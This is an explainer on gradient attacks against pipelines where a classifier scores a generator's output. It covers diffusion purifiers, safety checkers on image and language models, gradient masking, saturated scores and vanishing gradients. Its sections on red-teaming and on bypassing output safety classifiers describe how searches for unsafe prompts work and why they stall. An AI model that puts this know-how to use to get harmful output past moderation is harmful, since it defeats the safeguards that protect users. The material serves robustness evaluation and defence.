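# Gradient-based attacks on pipelines where a classifier follows a generator

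## Generators, classifiers and the gradient that links them

Many AI systems run two models in sequence. A generator G takes an input x and produces an image or a text, G(x). A classifier C then scores that output, C(G(x)), for example with the probability that a picture shows a cat or that a reply is safe. To change the score by changing the input, an attacker or a tester can use the gradient, a list of numbers that measure how fast the score changes as each part of the input changes. The gradient must pass back through the classifier and then through the generator, and by the end it is often too small, too noisy or too inaccurate to guide a search. The search then stalls, which leaves it unclear whether no input would have changed the verdict or whether such inputs exist and the gradient failed to lead to them.

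### Three chains

In the first chain, the generator protects the classifier. Image classifiers make mistakes on pictures that somebody has altered by amounts too small to notice, and a purifier removes the alteration before the picture reaches the classifier. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, a purifier built from a diffusion model, which produces images by removing noise in many small steps. DiffPure mixes the picture with random noise and then runs the denoising steps to recover a clean version, which goes to an ordinary classifier that needs no retraining. Adding more noise hides the alteration more thoroughly, but too much also destroys the object that the classifier has to name.

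In commercial image generators, the classifier C is a safety checker, and x is a prompt, sometimes with an image to edit. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a model trained to reason about content policies, which examines each finished image and blocks it if it breaks the rules, before the user sees anything. Other checks run earlier, on the request and any uploaded image, so C(G(x)) is only the final part of the system.

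Text classifiers do the same job behind language models. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an output classifier that produces its score through a small added layer. A version that phrased its verdict as a predicted word was more accurate, but the added layer made it simpler to score a reply while the user is reading it. The system halts the reply once the score crosses a threshold. Anthropic introduced it with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, according to a survey of safeguards in *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processors for language models. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out content in sensitive domains and a slower reasoning model to review it. Some deployed checks, such as Google DeepMind's probes on Gemini, do not have the form C(G(x)) because they read the model's internal activations instead of its finished text.

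### Attacks, size limits and access

An adversarial input is one that stays close to an ordinary input and yet receives the wrong label. To search for one, an attacker needs an objective L, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse, and a limit on how far the input may move. For images the usual limit, written ε, caps the change to every pixel value. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, for example, often used 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 steps out of 256. For a picture x with true label y, an attack on the whole chain looks for the change δ that solves

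$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(C(G(x+\delta)),\, y\big).$$

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the standard way to attempt this. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step of it, here applied to the chain, as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)\big).$$

The attack computes the gradient at the current picture and moves every pixel by a fixed amount α in whichever direction raises the objective. It then applies Π, which brings any pixel that has changed by more than ε in total back to that limit. It repeats these steps many times.

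Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final values of the objective clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their evidence came from single classifiers on two sets of small images, where the gradient was exact and took little compute to calculate. It doesn't guarantee that PGD will be as reliable when a long or random generator precedes the classifier.

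Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the system still classifies correctly under attack. It is an upper limit on the system's real resistance, because the attack may miss inputs that would fool the system. It also depends heavily on what the attacker is allowed to know. A taxonomy from the US standards agency, NIST (2025), distinguishes white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker can do little more than submit inputs and read the results. Gray-box attacks lie in between. The results may be scores, from which an attacker can estimate a gradient, or only labels, which reveal less.

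It matters a great deal whether an attacker knows both models in a chain or only one. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) used adversarial images that reduced an unprotected image classifier to 0% robust accuracy. Placing a purifier called EditorClean in front of the classifier raised this to 65.6%. But the attack used gradients from the classifier alone, so the result shows how well the purifier removes changes aimed at the unprotected classifier. An attacker who also has access to the purifier can target both models together. *PurSAMERE* (2026) reports separate attacks for attackers with and without this access. *NADD* (2026) reports 44.23% robust accuracy on ImageNet for a diffusion purifier designed to withstand white-box attacks. The purifiers and attacks differ too much to compare these percentages directly.

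Under Athalye and colleagues' convention, a white-box attacker knows how a defence draws its random numbers but not which numbers it will draw next.

### The chain rule for two models

Write z for the generator's output, so that z = G(x). Each number in z may depend on every number in x, and the Jacobian of the generator, J, is the table of all those dependencies: one row for each output, one column for each input, and in each cell the rate at which that output changes with that input. The gradient for the whole chain is then

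$$\nabla_x L = J^{\top}\,\nabla_z L .$$

The classifier's gradient measures how the objective changes with each part of the generated image or text, and the generator's Jacobian converts this into a gradient with respect to the generator's input.

A case with two numbers can be worked by hand. Let the input be x = (2, 1), let the generator output the product and the sum of the two numbers, and let the classifier's score, which also serves as the objective, be z₁² + z₂. The generator outputs (2, 3) and the score is 7. At that point the classifier's gradient is (2z₁, 1) = (4, 1). The rows of the Jacobian are (1, 2) for the product and (1, 1) for the sum. Multiplying down the columns gives

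$$1\cdot 4 + 1\cdot 1 = 5, \qquad 2\cdot 4 + 1\cdot 1 = 9,$$

so the input gradient is (5, 9). As a check, raising the second input from 1 to 1.01 should add about 0.09 to the score, and direct calculation gives 7.0904. Someone who looked only at the classifier's gradient, (4, 1), would have expected the first number to matter four times as much as the second. Through this generator the second matters nearly twice as much as the first.

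Suppose a different generator had a Jacobian with rows (1, 2) and (−4, −8) at the same point. The sums become 4 − 4 = 0 and 8 − 8 = 0, so the chain has a zero gradient. Any small change to the input moves the output in a direction that leaves the score unchanged. Neither model has a zero gradient by itself, so a tester who examined them separately would find nothing wrong with either.

Jacobians are usually far too large to write out in full. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers, so a purifier that takes such images and outputs images of the same size has a Jacobian with more than 22 billion entries. Software therefore computes the product without forming the Jacobian, working backwards through the generator one operation at a time. This normally requires the intermediate results of the forward run. Nie and colleagues point out that, for a diffusion purifier, the memory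 needed grows in proportion to the number of denoising steps. Inaccurate gradients often result from attempts to save that memory.

### Three different aims

People send gradients through such chains for different purposes, and a stalled search means something different for each.

An attack on a purifier aims at evasion, which means making the classifier err on the purified picture. The size limit keeps an altered picture of a cat looking like a cat, so "cat" remains the right answer and the attacker only has to make the classifier give a different one.

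In red teaming, a tester looks for a system's weaknesses by acting as an adversary. Wichers, Denison and Beirami (2024), in *Gradient-Based Language Model Red Teaming*, searched for prompts that lead a language model to give unsafe replies. Their method runs a prompt through the model, has a safety classifier score the reply, and uses the gradient to revise the prompt so that the safety score falls. Both models stay fixed. The prompt need not resemble any original, so there is no limit on how much it can change. Because the search relies on the classifier to measure safety, it can exploit the classifier's mistakes. Wichers and colleagues found that it sometimes produced prompts that set off the classifier even though the reply was harmless, because the classifier was reacting to the prompt. They tried a variant in which the classifier received only the reply, and they graded the results of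 every method with a separate, larger classifier.

Bypass, getting harmful output past the classifier, is harder to state as an objective because the generator must produce something harmful and the classifier must score that same output as safe. The easiest way to lower the classifier's harm score is to make the output harmless, so a gradient that only lowers the score will usually lead to output that is useless to the attacker, while one that only makes the output more harmful will usually raise the score. The better the classifier, the more directly the two requirements conflict, and with a perfect classifier no input could meet both. Harm is a matter of human judgement and has no gradient, so a search for bypasses needs a second measure of harm to stand in for that judgement, and this measure has errors of its own.

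OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT Images 2.5 illustrate the two conditions. On prompts written to produce forbidden images, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of the product's two models, gave a safe image in 77.0% of cases, the safeguards blocked 21.9%, and an unsafe image would have reached the user in 1.09%. Only that last group meets both conditions. In the sexual category, 10.4% of prompts ended in a safe image and 0.52% in an unsafe image that would have reached the user. For prompts about wrongdoing, the figures were 86.9% and 2.86%, so the category with the most unsafe attempts was not the one with the most bypasses. These figures don't isolate the effect of the final checker, since "blocked" may include requests the system refused before generating an image. The test also used a fixed set of prompts with no gradient search.

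Testing a generator alone covers only half of the requirement. The attempts to draw harmful answers from the model in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) ran without the company's production classifiers, so OpenAI describes the results as a measure of one layer.

Whether an attacker can use a gradient depends on their access to the models. Verma, Krishna and colleagues (2024), in *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)*, arrange attacks on language models by the access they need, from typing into an application, which anyone can do, to handling the model's internals and training data. Computing an exact gradient through the generator and the classifier requires the weights of both. For a closed commercial system, it is mostly the developer and invited testers who have them.

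### Masked and obfuscated gradients

Gradient masking is the general name for a missing or useless gradient. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, used the term for defences that leave a model without useful gradients, for instance by replacing a neural network with a classifier that copies the label of the nearest stored example. A masked gradient may be tiny, but Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, also lists gradients that point the wrong way or are too noisy. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) says that a defence masks its gradients if they do not usefully align with the direction to the nearest adversarial input.

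Masking limits the information available to an attack, but many adversarial inputs may remain. Papernot and colleagues demonstrated this with an attack that did not use the target's gradient. They trained a substitute model to imitate the target, built adversarial inputs on the substitute, and submitted them to the target. Against a defence that prepared the target for small changes (a setting of 0.15), up to 71.25% of these inputs still caused errors. When the defence prepared it for changes twice as large, the attack stopped working. The weaker setting had mostly hidden the errors from gradient-based attacks, while the stronger one had removed many of them, at least judging by this attack. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) warns that a defence may depend on masking even when its designers tried to avoid it.

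Athalye and colleagues introduced a narrower term, obfuscated gradients, for masking that necessarily results from how a defence is built, and divided it into three kinds.

- **Shattered gradients** do not exist or are incorrect. The cause may be an operation with no derivative or a numerical fault. A language model that draws its next word at random from a list breaks the gradient in this way, because the choice jumps from one word to another with nothing in between.
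- **Stochastic gradients** vary from run to run because the defence uses fresh randomness each time. DiffPure adds new noise to every picture, so a gradient from one run describes a purifier that the next run will not repeat.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** arise when a defence applies a network over and over, feeding each output back in as the next input. The Jacobian of the whole is then the product of the Jacobians of the steps. If every step halves the gradient, ten steps divide it by 1,024; if every step doubles it, ten steps multiply it by as much.

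Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had accepted in 2018, and whose designers argued that they withstood white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the team broke six of these completely and one partially. They used a differentiable stand-in for shattered gradients (BPDA), an average over many runs for stochastic ones (EOT), and a change of variables for vanishing or exploding ones. All nine defences were for image classification, and only some placed a generator before the classifier, so the proportion does not directly apply to moderation systems.

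A single chain can have several of these faults at once. DiffPure is random and runs through many steps, and a language model adds word choices that have no derivative. A search can also stall without any of these faults. In the hand-worked case where the two sums came to zero, the objective was flat at that point, even though both models were smooth, the calculation was exact and nothing was random.

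## Flat objectives: when small input changes leave the verdict unchanged

In that hand-worked case, both models were smooth, but the gradient vanished because the classifier's gradient happened to be perpendicular to every direction in which small input changes could move the generator's output. More often, the objective is flat because the classifier is so confident that its score hardly changes, or because a hard threshold hides the score. The generator can also return nearly the same output for many inputs, as when a language model answers thousands of prompts with one stock refusal.

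A formula for the whole chain shows where each cause acts. Most classifiers first compute a raw number, the logit, and then squash it into a probability p between 0 and 1. The letter z, which stood for the generator's output above, is also the customary one for a logit and has that meaning from here on. The chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x\, p = \frac{dp}{dz}\; J^{\top}\, \nabla_{G(x)}\, z .$$

The first factor comes from the squashing step, J is the generator's Jacobian, and the last factor measures how the logit responds to changes in the generated image or text. If any factor is zero, the product is zero.

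### Saturated scores

For a classifier with two outcomes, the squashing function is normally the sigmoid, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Its derivative is

$$\frac{dp}{dz} = \frac{e^{-z}}{(1+e^{-z})^2} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}\cdot\frac{e^{-z}}{1+e^{-z}} = p(1-p),$$

because the second fraction equals 1 − p. The derivative reaches its largest value, 0.25, at z = 0. At z = −10, p is about 0.000045 and 1 − p is almost 1, so the derivative is about 0.000045. At z = 10 the two factors swap places and the product is the same. At either end the score responds about 5,500 times less to a change in the logit than it does in the middle.

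A small gradient need not stop PGD, which uses only the sign of each entry, so multiplying the whole gradient by 0.000045 changes none of its steps. PGD stops when the computer rounds the gradient to zero, because zero has no sign. At z = 20 the true derivative is about 0.000000002. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026) explain in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* that computers store numbers near 0 much more finely than numbers near 1, and that 32-bit arithmetic loses anything below roughly 10⁻⁷ when adding it to 1. So 1 + e^(−20) becomes 1, p becomes exactly 1, and p(1 − p) becomes exactly 0. At z = −20 the derivative stays nonzero, because p itself is tiny and the computer can store it accurately.

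A classifier loses its gradient above a logit of about 16.6 in 32-bit arithmetic and 36.7 in 64-bit. In bf16, a 16-bit format common in large models, the cut-off is only 5.5, which corresponds to a probability of 99.6%, not an unusually high confidence for a classifier.

This zero is an artefact of the order in which the software does the arithmetic. Computing the derivative as e^(−z)/(1 + e^(−z))² keeps the small number in the numerator, where rounding does not remove it. Barron and colleagues apply the same idea to softmax, the version of the sigmoid for many classes, and get accurate gradients until the leading class is about 88 ahead, where e^(−88) is too small for normal 32-bit storage. They wanted to repair training, but attacks use the same arithmetic. When the lead is between 16.6 and 88, standard code loses the term for the leading class but keeps the terms for all the others, so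 an attack on such a classifier receives a gradient that is nonzero but wrong.

### Choosing the loss

An attacker with access to the classifier can replace p with another quantity that increases with p. The best inputs stay the same, but the slopes differ. The derivative of p with respect to the logit is p(1 − p), and dividing it by p gives the derivative of log p, which is 1 − p. Similarly, the derivative of log(1 − p) is −p, and the derivative of the logit itself is always 1.

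| Objective | Derivative | At z = −10 | At z = 0 | At z = 10 | Usable when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | p(1 − p) | 0.000045 | 0.25 | 0.000045 | p is in the middle |
| log p | 1 − p | 0.99995 | 0.5 | 0.000045 | p is low or in the middle |
| log(1 − p) | −p | −0.000045 | −0.5 | −0.99995 | p is high or in the middle |
| z | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | always |

Let p be the probability that an output is unsafe, and let z be its logit. An attacker can maximize log p to raise a score that starts near 0, or log(1 − p) to lower one that starts near 1. The logit works as an objective in both cases. Computing p before taking log(1 − p) can still cause numerical errors. At z = 20, p rounds to 1 in single precision, so the code takes the logarithm of zero and the chain rule multiplies an infinite derivative by zero. Computing the logarithm directly from z avoids this.

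Most attacks on image classifiers take their objective from training. Cross-entropy is −log p for the true label, and the size of its gradient with respect to that label's logit is 1 − p, which is almost zero when the classifier is right and confident. A small gradient suits training, where an example the model already gets right needs little correction, but an attack starts from such an example. An attack that aims for one particular wrong label has an easier start, because the probability of that label is near 0, where the logarithm is steep.

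Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, compared seven objectives for attacks of this second kind on handwritten digits. With randomly chosen wrong labels, an objective based on the label's probability found an adversarial image in 55% of cases, while objectives based on the logarithm of that probability and on logits succeeded every time. For the hardest wrong labels, the probability objective's success rate fell to 24% and the other two stayed at 100%. These figures are for one method of keeping pixels within their valid range, but the ordering was the same for the other two methods they tried.

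A tiny gradient can also cause problems for their attack before it rounds to zero. The attack adds the objective, multiplied by a fixed weight, to a measure of how far the image has moved. For one of the weaker objectives, the average gradient was 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial one, about half a million times as large. A weight large enough to start the search is far too large once the image has moved, so the attack changes the image more than necessary.

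Saturation also made a well-known defence appear to work. Defensive distillation divides a network's logits by a constant, such as 100, during training but not in use. With a constant of 100, the logits then come out about 100 times too large, and the gradients round to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. In the defence's original tests on digits, raising the constant from 1 to 100 cut an attack's success rate from 91% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner attacked the logits and succeeded on every image, and the size of the change they needed was almost uncorrelated with the constant. They also found that dividing the logits by 100 again made one older attack work again but not another, a single-step method, and they could not explain why.

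In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) isolated the effect of the loss on dozens of published defences by changing it and leaving the rest of the attack alone. One classifier, which labelled 81.30% of unaltered images correctly, kept 78.94% robust accuracy against cross-entropy and about 40% against the difference between logits. All seven versions of PGD that they ran, with different step sizes and momentum, gave the same 78.94%. This is what one would expect if the gradient were exactly zero, because changing the step size would then have no effect. For another classifier, robust accuracy was about 86% against cross-entropy and under 2% against the difference between logits.

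These two cases are extreme. Across all the models in that comparison, average accuracy under the most reliable ordinary version of PGD was 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.42% with the logit difference. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern with 100-step attacks in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*. The first of those two classifiers scored 79.12% with cross-entropy and 40.07% with the logit difference, but for most other models the two results differed by three points or less, and for a few, cross-entropy gave a slightly stronger attack.

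Another remedy keeps cross-entropy and rescales the logits. Multiplying all of them by the same positive number never changes which label scores highest, but it changes how saturated the probabilities are. Yu and colleagues divide the logits by the gap between the top two, then multiply by a factor that they recompute at every step to keep rounding errors small. If the logits of two classes are 20 apart, dividing by 20 reduces the gap to 1. The gradient with respect to the original logits is then about 0.013, where standard code would have returned zero for the leading class. With two classes the best factor is about 1.28, which makes the gradient only 4% larger than a factor of 1 does. This fits their results on the saturated classifier, where the calculated factor gave 40.12% and a factor of 1 gave 40.15%. Shrinking the logits is not always right, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware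 Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) attacked a defence by multiplying them by 10.

Croce and Hein's DLR loss divides the correct class's lead by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, so multiplying all the logits by the same factor doesn't change it. In their tests, an attack with this loss was never more than 12 points behind the best attack on the same model, while one with cross-entropy was as much as 89 points behind. DLR needs at least three classes, so it doesn't apply to a checker that only separates safe from unsafe, but the plain logit is enough there.

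With many classes, cross-entropy can misdirect a search even when its gradient has not vanished. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives an example that can be put into numbers as follows. Suppose there are ten classes and the first is correct. At point A, the probabilities are 0.11 for the correct class, 0.09 for the second and 0.10 for each of the rest. At point B, they are 0.49 for the correct class, 0.51 for the second and zero for the others. Cross-entropy is about 2.21 at A and 0.71 at B, so an attack that maximises it ranks A above B, even though the classifier is right at A and wrong at B. The probability of the most likely wrong class minus that of the correct class is −0.01 at A and 0.02 at B, so maximising this difference correctly ranks B higher. With only two classes, the conflict can't arise because cross-entropy increases whenever this difference does.

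The verdict on a new defence still depends on which loss the attack uses. *Neural Uncertainty Principle* (2026) describes a defence that hides part of the input and resists attacks based on cross-entropy, but loses almost all its accuracy against DLR. Adding a penalty on the logits during training raised accuracy against DLR from 0.20% to 28.36% on one network but only from 13.96% to 15.91% on another, and made the cross-entropy results somewhat worse. Papers now commonly report several losses for this reason. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) tests its defence with cross-entropy, a logit difference and a projection-based loss, and separately with up to 500 attack steps. Agreement between losses is good evidence against a saturated final layer but weaker evidence against flatness elsewhere, because every loss's gradient passes back through the same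 earlier layers and, in a chain, through the same generator.

### Thresholds and verdicts

A penalty such as max(0, p − 0.5) has a slope of 1 with respect to p when the score p is above 0.5, and is flat at zero below that. This works for an attacker lowering a high score to 0.5, because the gradient vanishes only once the score gets there. Carlini and Wagner use this flatness deliberately. Their preferred objective goes flat once the wrong label leads by a margin κ, after which the search mainly reduces the size of the change. But an attacker who starts from a score of 0.1 and tries to push it over the threshold by maximising max(0, p − 0.5) gets a gradient of zero. Replacing p with the logit doesn't help if the threshold stays in place.

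Clipping has a similar effect. Suppose an attack lets a pixel value grow freely, then clips it to a maximum of 1 before passing it to the model. Values of 1.1 and 1.3 then produce the same image, so the derivative for that pixel is zero and the gradient can't show that lowering the pixel would help. Carlini and Wagner avoid such flat spots by writing each pixel as a smooth function whose values stay within the valid range. A generator that clips its output also blocks the gradient at every clipped pixel. The attacker can't simply avoid this by writing the input differently, because the clipping happens inside the generator.

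A yes-or-no verdict is flatter still. If the system outputs 1 when p is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise, the derivative of its output with respect to p is zero everywhere except at 0.5, where it is undefined. Outputs that score 0.51 and 0.99 receive the same verdict and the same zero gradient, although the first is much closer to passing. An attacker with the weights can differentiate p instead of the verdict, but one who sees only verdicts has to search without a gradient.

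Jumps can also occur inside a classifier. Croce and Hein tested a classifier with a discontinuous activation function, and its designers had reported 52.4% robust accuracy. Gradient attacks reduced this to about 32%. A gradient-free random search reduced it to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images, using 10,000 tries and 10 restarts per image.

### A classifier built to have no gradient

Yu and Gao (2021), in *Robust and Information-theoretically Safe Bias Classifier against Adversarial Attacks*, took flatness as a design goal. They start from a network whose only non-linear operation is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Such a network divides the space of inputs into regions and is a plain linear function inside each one:

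$$F(x) = W_x\,x + B_x .$$

The slope W and the constant B are fixed within each region and change only between regions. For example, a network with one input that outputs 0 below x = 1 and 2x − 2 above it has a constant of 0 in the first region and −2 in the second. Yu and Gao discard the sloping part and classify by the constants alone. The result does not change within a region, so its derivative there is zero.

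The constants carry little information in an ordinary network, where they gave the right label for only 15.62% of test images of handwritten digits. Training on adversarial images with a loss that rewards the constants raised this to 99.09%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the bias classifier labelled 82.84% of unaltered images correctly, slightly more than a comparable adversarially trained network that classified in the usual way.

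The safety claim, that a gradient attack on this classifier "becomes a black-box attack", holds for an attacker who differentiates the constants and gets zeros. But the full network F still has a usable gradient, which the system itself needs to compute B. Yu and Gao ran PGD on F and checked whether the resulting images fooled the bias classifier. On CIFAR-10 it mislabelled 41%, 58% and 77% of images at per-pixel limits of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, compared with about 17% with no attack. At the more usual limit of 8/255, a separate test gave 41.1%. The comparable network did worse, mislabelling 54%, 77% and 90% at the three larger limits, but the attack on it used its own gradient, while the attack on the bias classifier used F's.

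They then added a random linear term to F. This leaves the constants unchanged but swamps the slope with random numbers, so an attack on F moves in a random direction. They proved that one form of attack then does no better than chance, as long as the network's structure and parameters stay secret. In their experiment, the error rates on CIFAR-10 fell to 19%, 20% and 22% at the same three limits.

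But the classifier's constants were the same in both experiments, so every image that fooled it in the first still fooled it in the second. The fall from 77% to 22% measures how well the random term kept one attack from finding those images. Under the usual white-box assumption, the attacker knows the term and can subtract it to recover the original gradient.

### Generators that return the same output

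So far the flatness has come from the classifier, and the attacker could avoid most of it by using a different objective. Flatness in the generator is harder to avoid. The rank of the generator's Jacobian is the number of independent directions in which its output can move when the input changes slightly. If the rank is low, multiplying the classifier's gradient by the transposed Jacobian removes every component orthogonal to those directions.

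A purifier for images of two pixels shows the effect. Suppose it has learned that the pixels of a clean image are always equal, and so replaces every input by the nearest image with two equal pixels. It turns (3, 1) into (2, 2), and in general it replaces both pixels by their average. Every entry of its Jacobian is ½ and the rank is 1. If the classifier is very steep, with a gradient of (100, −100), the chain's gradient is

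$$\tfrac12\cdot 100 - \tfrac12\cdot 100 = 0$$

for each pixel. With a classifier gradient of (100, 0) it would be (50, 50), since raising both pixels together does change the output.

Here the zero derivative is accurate, because raising one pixel and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the purified image unchanged. The purifier has removed that line of attack. By contrast, a purifier that returns the nearer of two stored clean images has a Jacobian of zero everywhere except halfway between them. Just short of halfway, a small change to the input can switch the output to the other image, and perhaps change the label, yet the gradient is zero there, just as it is for inputs that no small change could affect.

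Alirezaei and Tasdizen (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Classification by Conditional Generative Model Inversion*, apply this reasoning to Defense-GAN, a purifier that replaces a picture with the closest image its generator can produce. They expect the purifier's gradient to be very small almost everywhere, because many pictures share the same closest image, and to cancel the classifier's gradient in the chain rule. They do not measure this, and the claim is probably too strong. If the generator can vary its images in 100 independent ways, changes along those 100 directions still get through an ideal purifier. In a 784-pixel picture, changes along the other 684 directions are lost, which is enough to weaken a gradient badly without making it zero.

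Their own classifier uses a generator differently. For each possible label it searches for the generated image of that kind closest to the input, and then picks the label with the best match, mainly by distance. The input x therefore appears in the decision itself as well as inside the generator. For half the squared distance between x and the generated image g, the gradient is

$$(J - I)^{\top}(g - x),$$

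where J is the Jacobian of the search that produces g from x, and I is the identity matrix. When J is close to zero this leaves x − g, the direction from the generated image to the input, which is a usable gradient.

An attack can now make progress. PGD with a limit of 0.3 per pixel reduced accuracy from 97.50% to 85.77% on handwritten digits and from 84.48% to 36.92% on pictures of clothing. These figures may still overstate robustness. Alirezaei and Tasdizen had the attack maximise a thresholded penalty that is zero whenever the correct label leads every other label by more than 1 on their matching score. Any image with such a lead would have given the attack no gradient at its starting point. The number of images affected depends on the scale of the scores. Attacking the plain difference between the scores would show whether the penalty had weakened the attack.

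Stock refusals and blank images give the simplest examples of flat generators. When a language model gives the same refusal to every prompt in some neighbourhood, small changes to the prompt don't change its output, so the Jacobian there is zero. Choosing words one at a time is a separate obstacle, but a smoothed version that passes on word probabilities would be nearly as flat, because those probabilities are saturated when the model is almost certain of each word of its refusal. A product that replaces blocked pictures with a blank one has the same effect on an image checker.

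In these cases a better loss for the classifier doesn't help, because the generator's Jacobian multiplies whatever gradient the classifier supplies. The search must either move far enough to change the output or use an objective that depends on the input in another way, as the distance in the inversion classifier does.

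## Vanishing and exploding gradients in long generators

A generator that applies a network dozens or hundreds of times can also lose the gradient gradually. Each pass may change the gradient's size by only a few per cent, but these changes multiply.

### A product of Jacobians

Write h₀ for the input x, and let step t turn h_{t−1} into h_t, so that after T steps h_T is the generator's output. Let J_t be the Jacobian of step t alone. By the chain rule, going back through the last step multiplies the gradient by the transpose of J_T, going back through the step before it multiplies the result by the transpose of J_{T−1}, and so on down to the input:

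$$\nabla_x L = J_1^{\top} J_2^{\top} \cdots J_T^{\top}\, \nabla_{h_T} L .$$

If every step multiplies the gradient by 0.9, 100 steps multiply it by 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.000027. If every step multiplies it by 1.1, 100 steps multiply it by about 13,800, making the final gradient about 500 million times larger than in the first case.

In practice, a Jacobian can shrink some directions while stretching others. For example, in a two-pixel image, each step might multiply by 1.1 any change that raises both pixels together, and by 0.9 any change that raises one and lowers the other. After 100 steps, the first kind of change has about 500 million times the effect of the second. 32-bit floating-point numbers carry only about seven significant digits, so when the software adds the two contributions to get each pixel's gradient, the smaller one is lost. PGD then always moves both pixels in the same direction.

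Very large gradients are also accurate only over very small distances. With a factor of 13,800, a linear estimate implies that changing the input by 0.001 will change the output by 13.8, which is impossible when pixel values run from 0 to 1. A typical PGD step is even larger, at 2/255, or about 0.008. Each step therefore goes beyond the range where the gradient is accurate, and the search jumps around instead of steadily increasing the loss.

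A tiny gradient can be accurate, as the zero gradient was for the averaging purifier in the previous section. If every step multiplies every change by 0.9, at every input within the size limit, an alteration of 8/255 becomes a difference of less than one millionth in the purified picture. A vanishing gradient hides adversarial inputs only when it is small where the search starts and larger elsewhere within the limit, or when the software loses a gradient that exists.

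A long chain does not have to produce an extreme product. In a diffusion model, each denoising step adds a small correction to the picture, so its Jacobian is close to the identity matrix, and using more steps makes each correction smaller. If T steps each multiply the gradient by 1 − 1/T, the product is 0.366 for 100 steps and 0.368 for 1,000. *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* (2026) tested a small diffusion process for drawing from a list of categories. Adding steps made the gradients much more variable when the process ran almost to its noise-free end, but made little difference when it stopped earlier.

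*ADT* (2025) describes gradients that explode over 50 steps in a method for training image generators. Its formula counts only the direct path from each noisy picture to the next and leaves out the path through the network. For a common sampler, each step contributes a factor of α_{t−1}/α_t, where α is the weight of the clean picture in the mixture of picture and noise. When these factors are multiplied, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving α₀/α_T. If the starting picture is almost pure noise, with α_T = 0.01, the product is about 100. A purifier instead starts from a real picture and multiplies it by α_T when adding the noise, and in the backward pass this factor cancels the growth exactly. Any vanishing or explosion that remains in a purifier with this sampler must come from the path through the network.

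### When a small gradient becomes zero

Like saturation, scaling the whole gradient by 0.000027 doesn't affect PGD's sign steps. An attack that moves by the gradient times a fixed step size would slow down by the same factor and appear to stop. Adam, an optimiser that many attacks use, slows down only when the gradient is very small. It divides the gradient by a running average of its size, which cancels uniform scaling, but it also adds a small constant to that average, usually 10⁻⁸, to avoid dividing by zero. For a gradient near 10⁻⁹, the constant outweighs the average, and the steps shrink to about a tenth of their normal length.

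A saturated classifier makes the gradient even smaller. At a logit of −10, the sigmoid contributes a factor of 0.000045, which multiplied by the generator's 0.000027 gives about 1.2 × 10⁻⁹. A 32-bit float can represent this, since its smallest positive value is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, as *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) notes in a study of attacks on voting systems. In half precision, the older 16-bit format, the smallest positive value is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so the gradient becomes zero and PGD stops. The other common 16-bit format, bf16, keeps fewer digits but has nearly the same range as 32-bit arithmetic, so the gradient stays nonzero.

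The next table extends the example by showing how many steps of 0.9 take the product below the smallest positive number in each of four formats. The thresholds for three of the formats come from Yu and colleagues.

| Format | Smallest positive number | Steps, starting from 1 | Steps, starting from 0.000045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half precision (16-bit) | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 158 | 63 |
| bf16 (16-bit) | 9 × 10⁻⁴¹ | 875 | 780 |
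| 32-bit | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵ | 980 | 885 |
| 64-bit | 5 × 10⁻³²⁴ | 7,070 | 6,970 |

Either of two changes would keep the half-precision gradient from rounding to zero. Using the logit as the objective removes the factor of 0.000045 and leaves 0.000027, which the format can store. Multiplying the objective by 10,000 before computing the gradient also works, because it scales up every intermediate value without changing any signs.

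Rounding error can corrupt a gradient before it shrinks to zero. The averaging purifier gave each pixel a gradient of 50 − 50 = 0. If rounding leaves 0.000004 instead, PGD moves the pixel as far as it would for a gradient of 4,000, in a direction determined by rounding error. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) found that many images on which an attack failed had a loss below 10⁻⁸, and concluded that failure in such cases is not evidence of robustness.

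A zero gradient can have causes other than a long generator. *Busting the Paper Ballot* traced the zero gradients in its PGD experiments to the classifier's final softmax layer and to 32-bit arithmetic, with no long chain involved. A tester can locate the fault by recording the gradient's size after each step of the backward pass.

### PixelDefend and Defense-GAN

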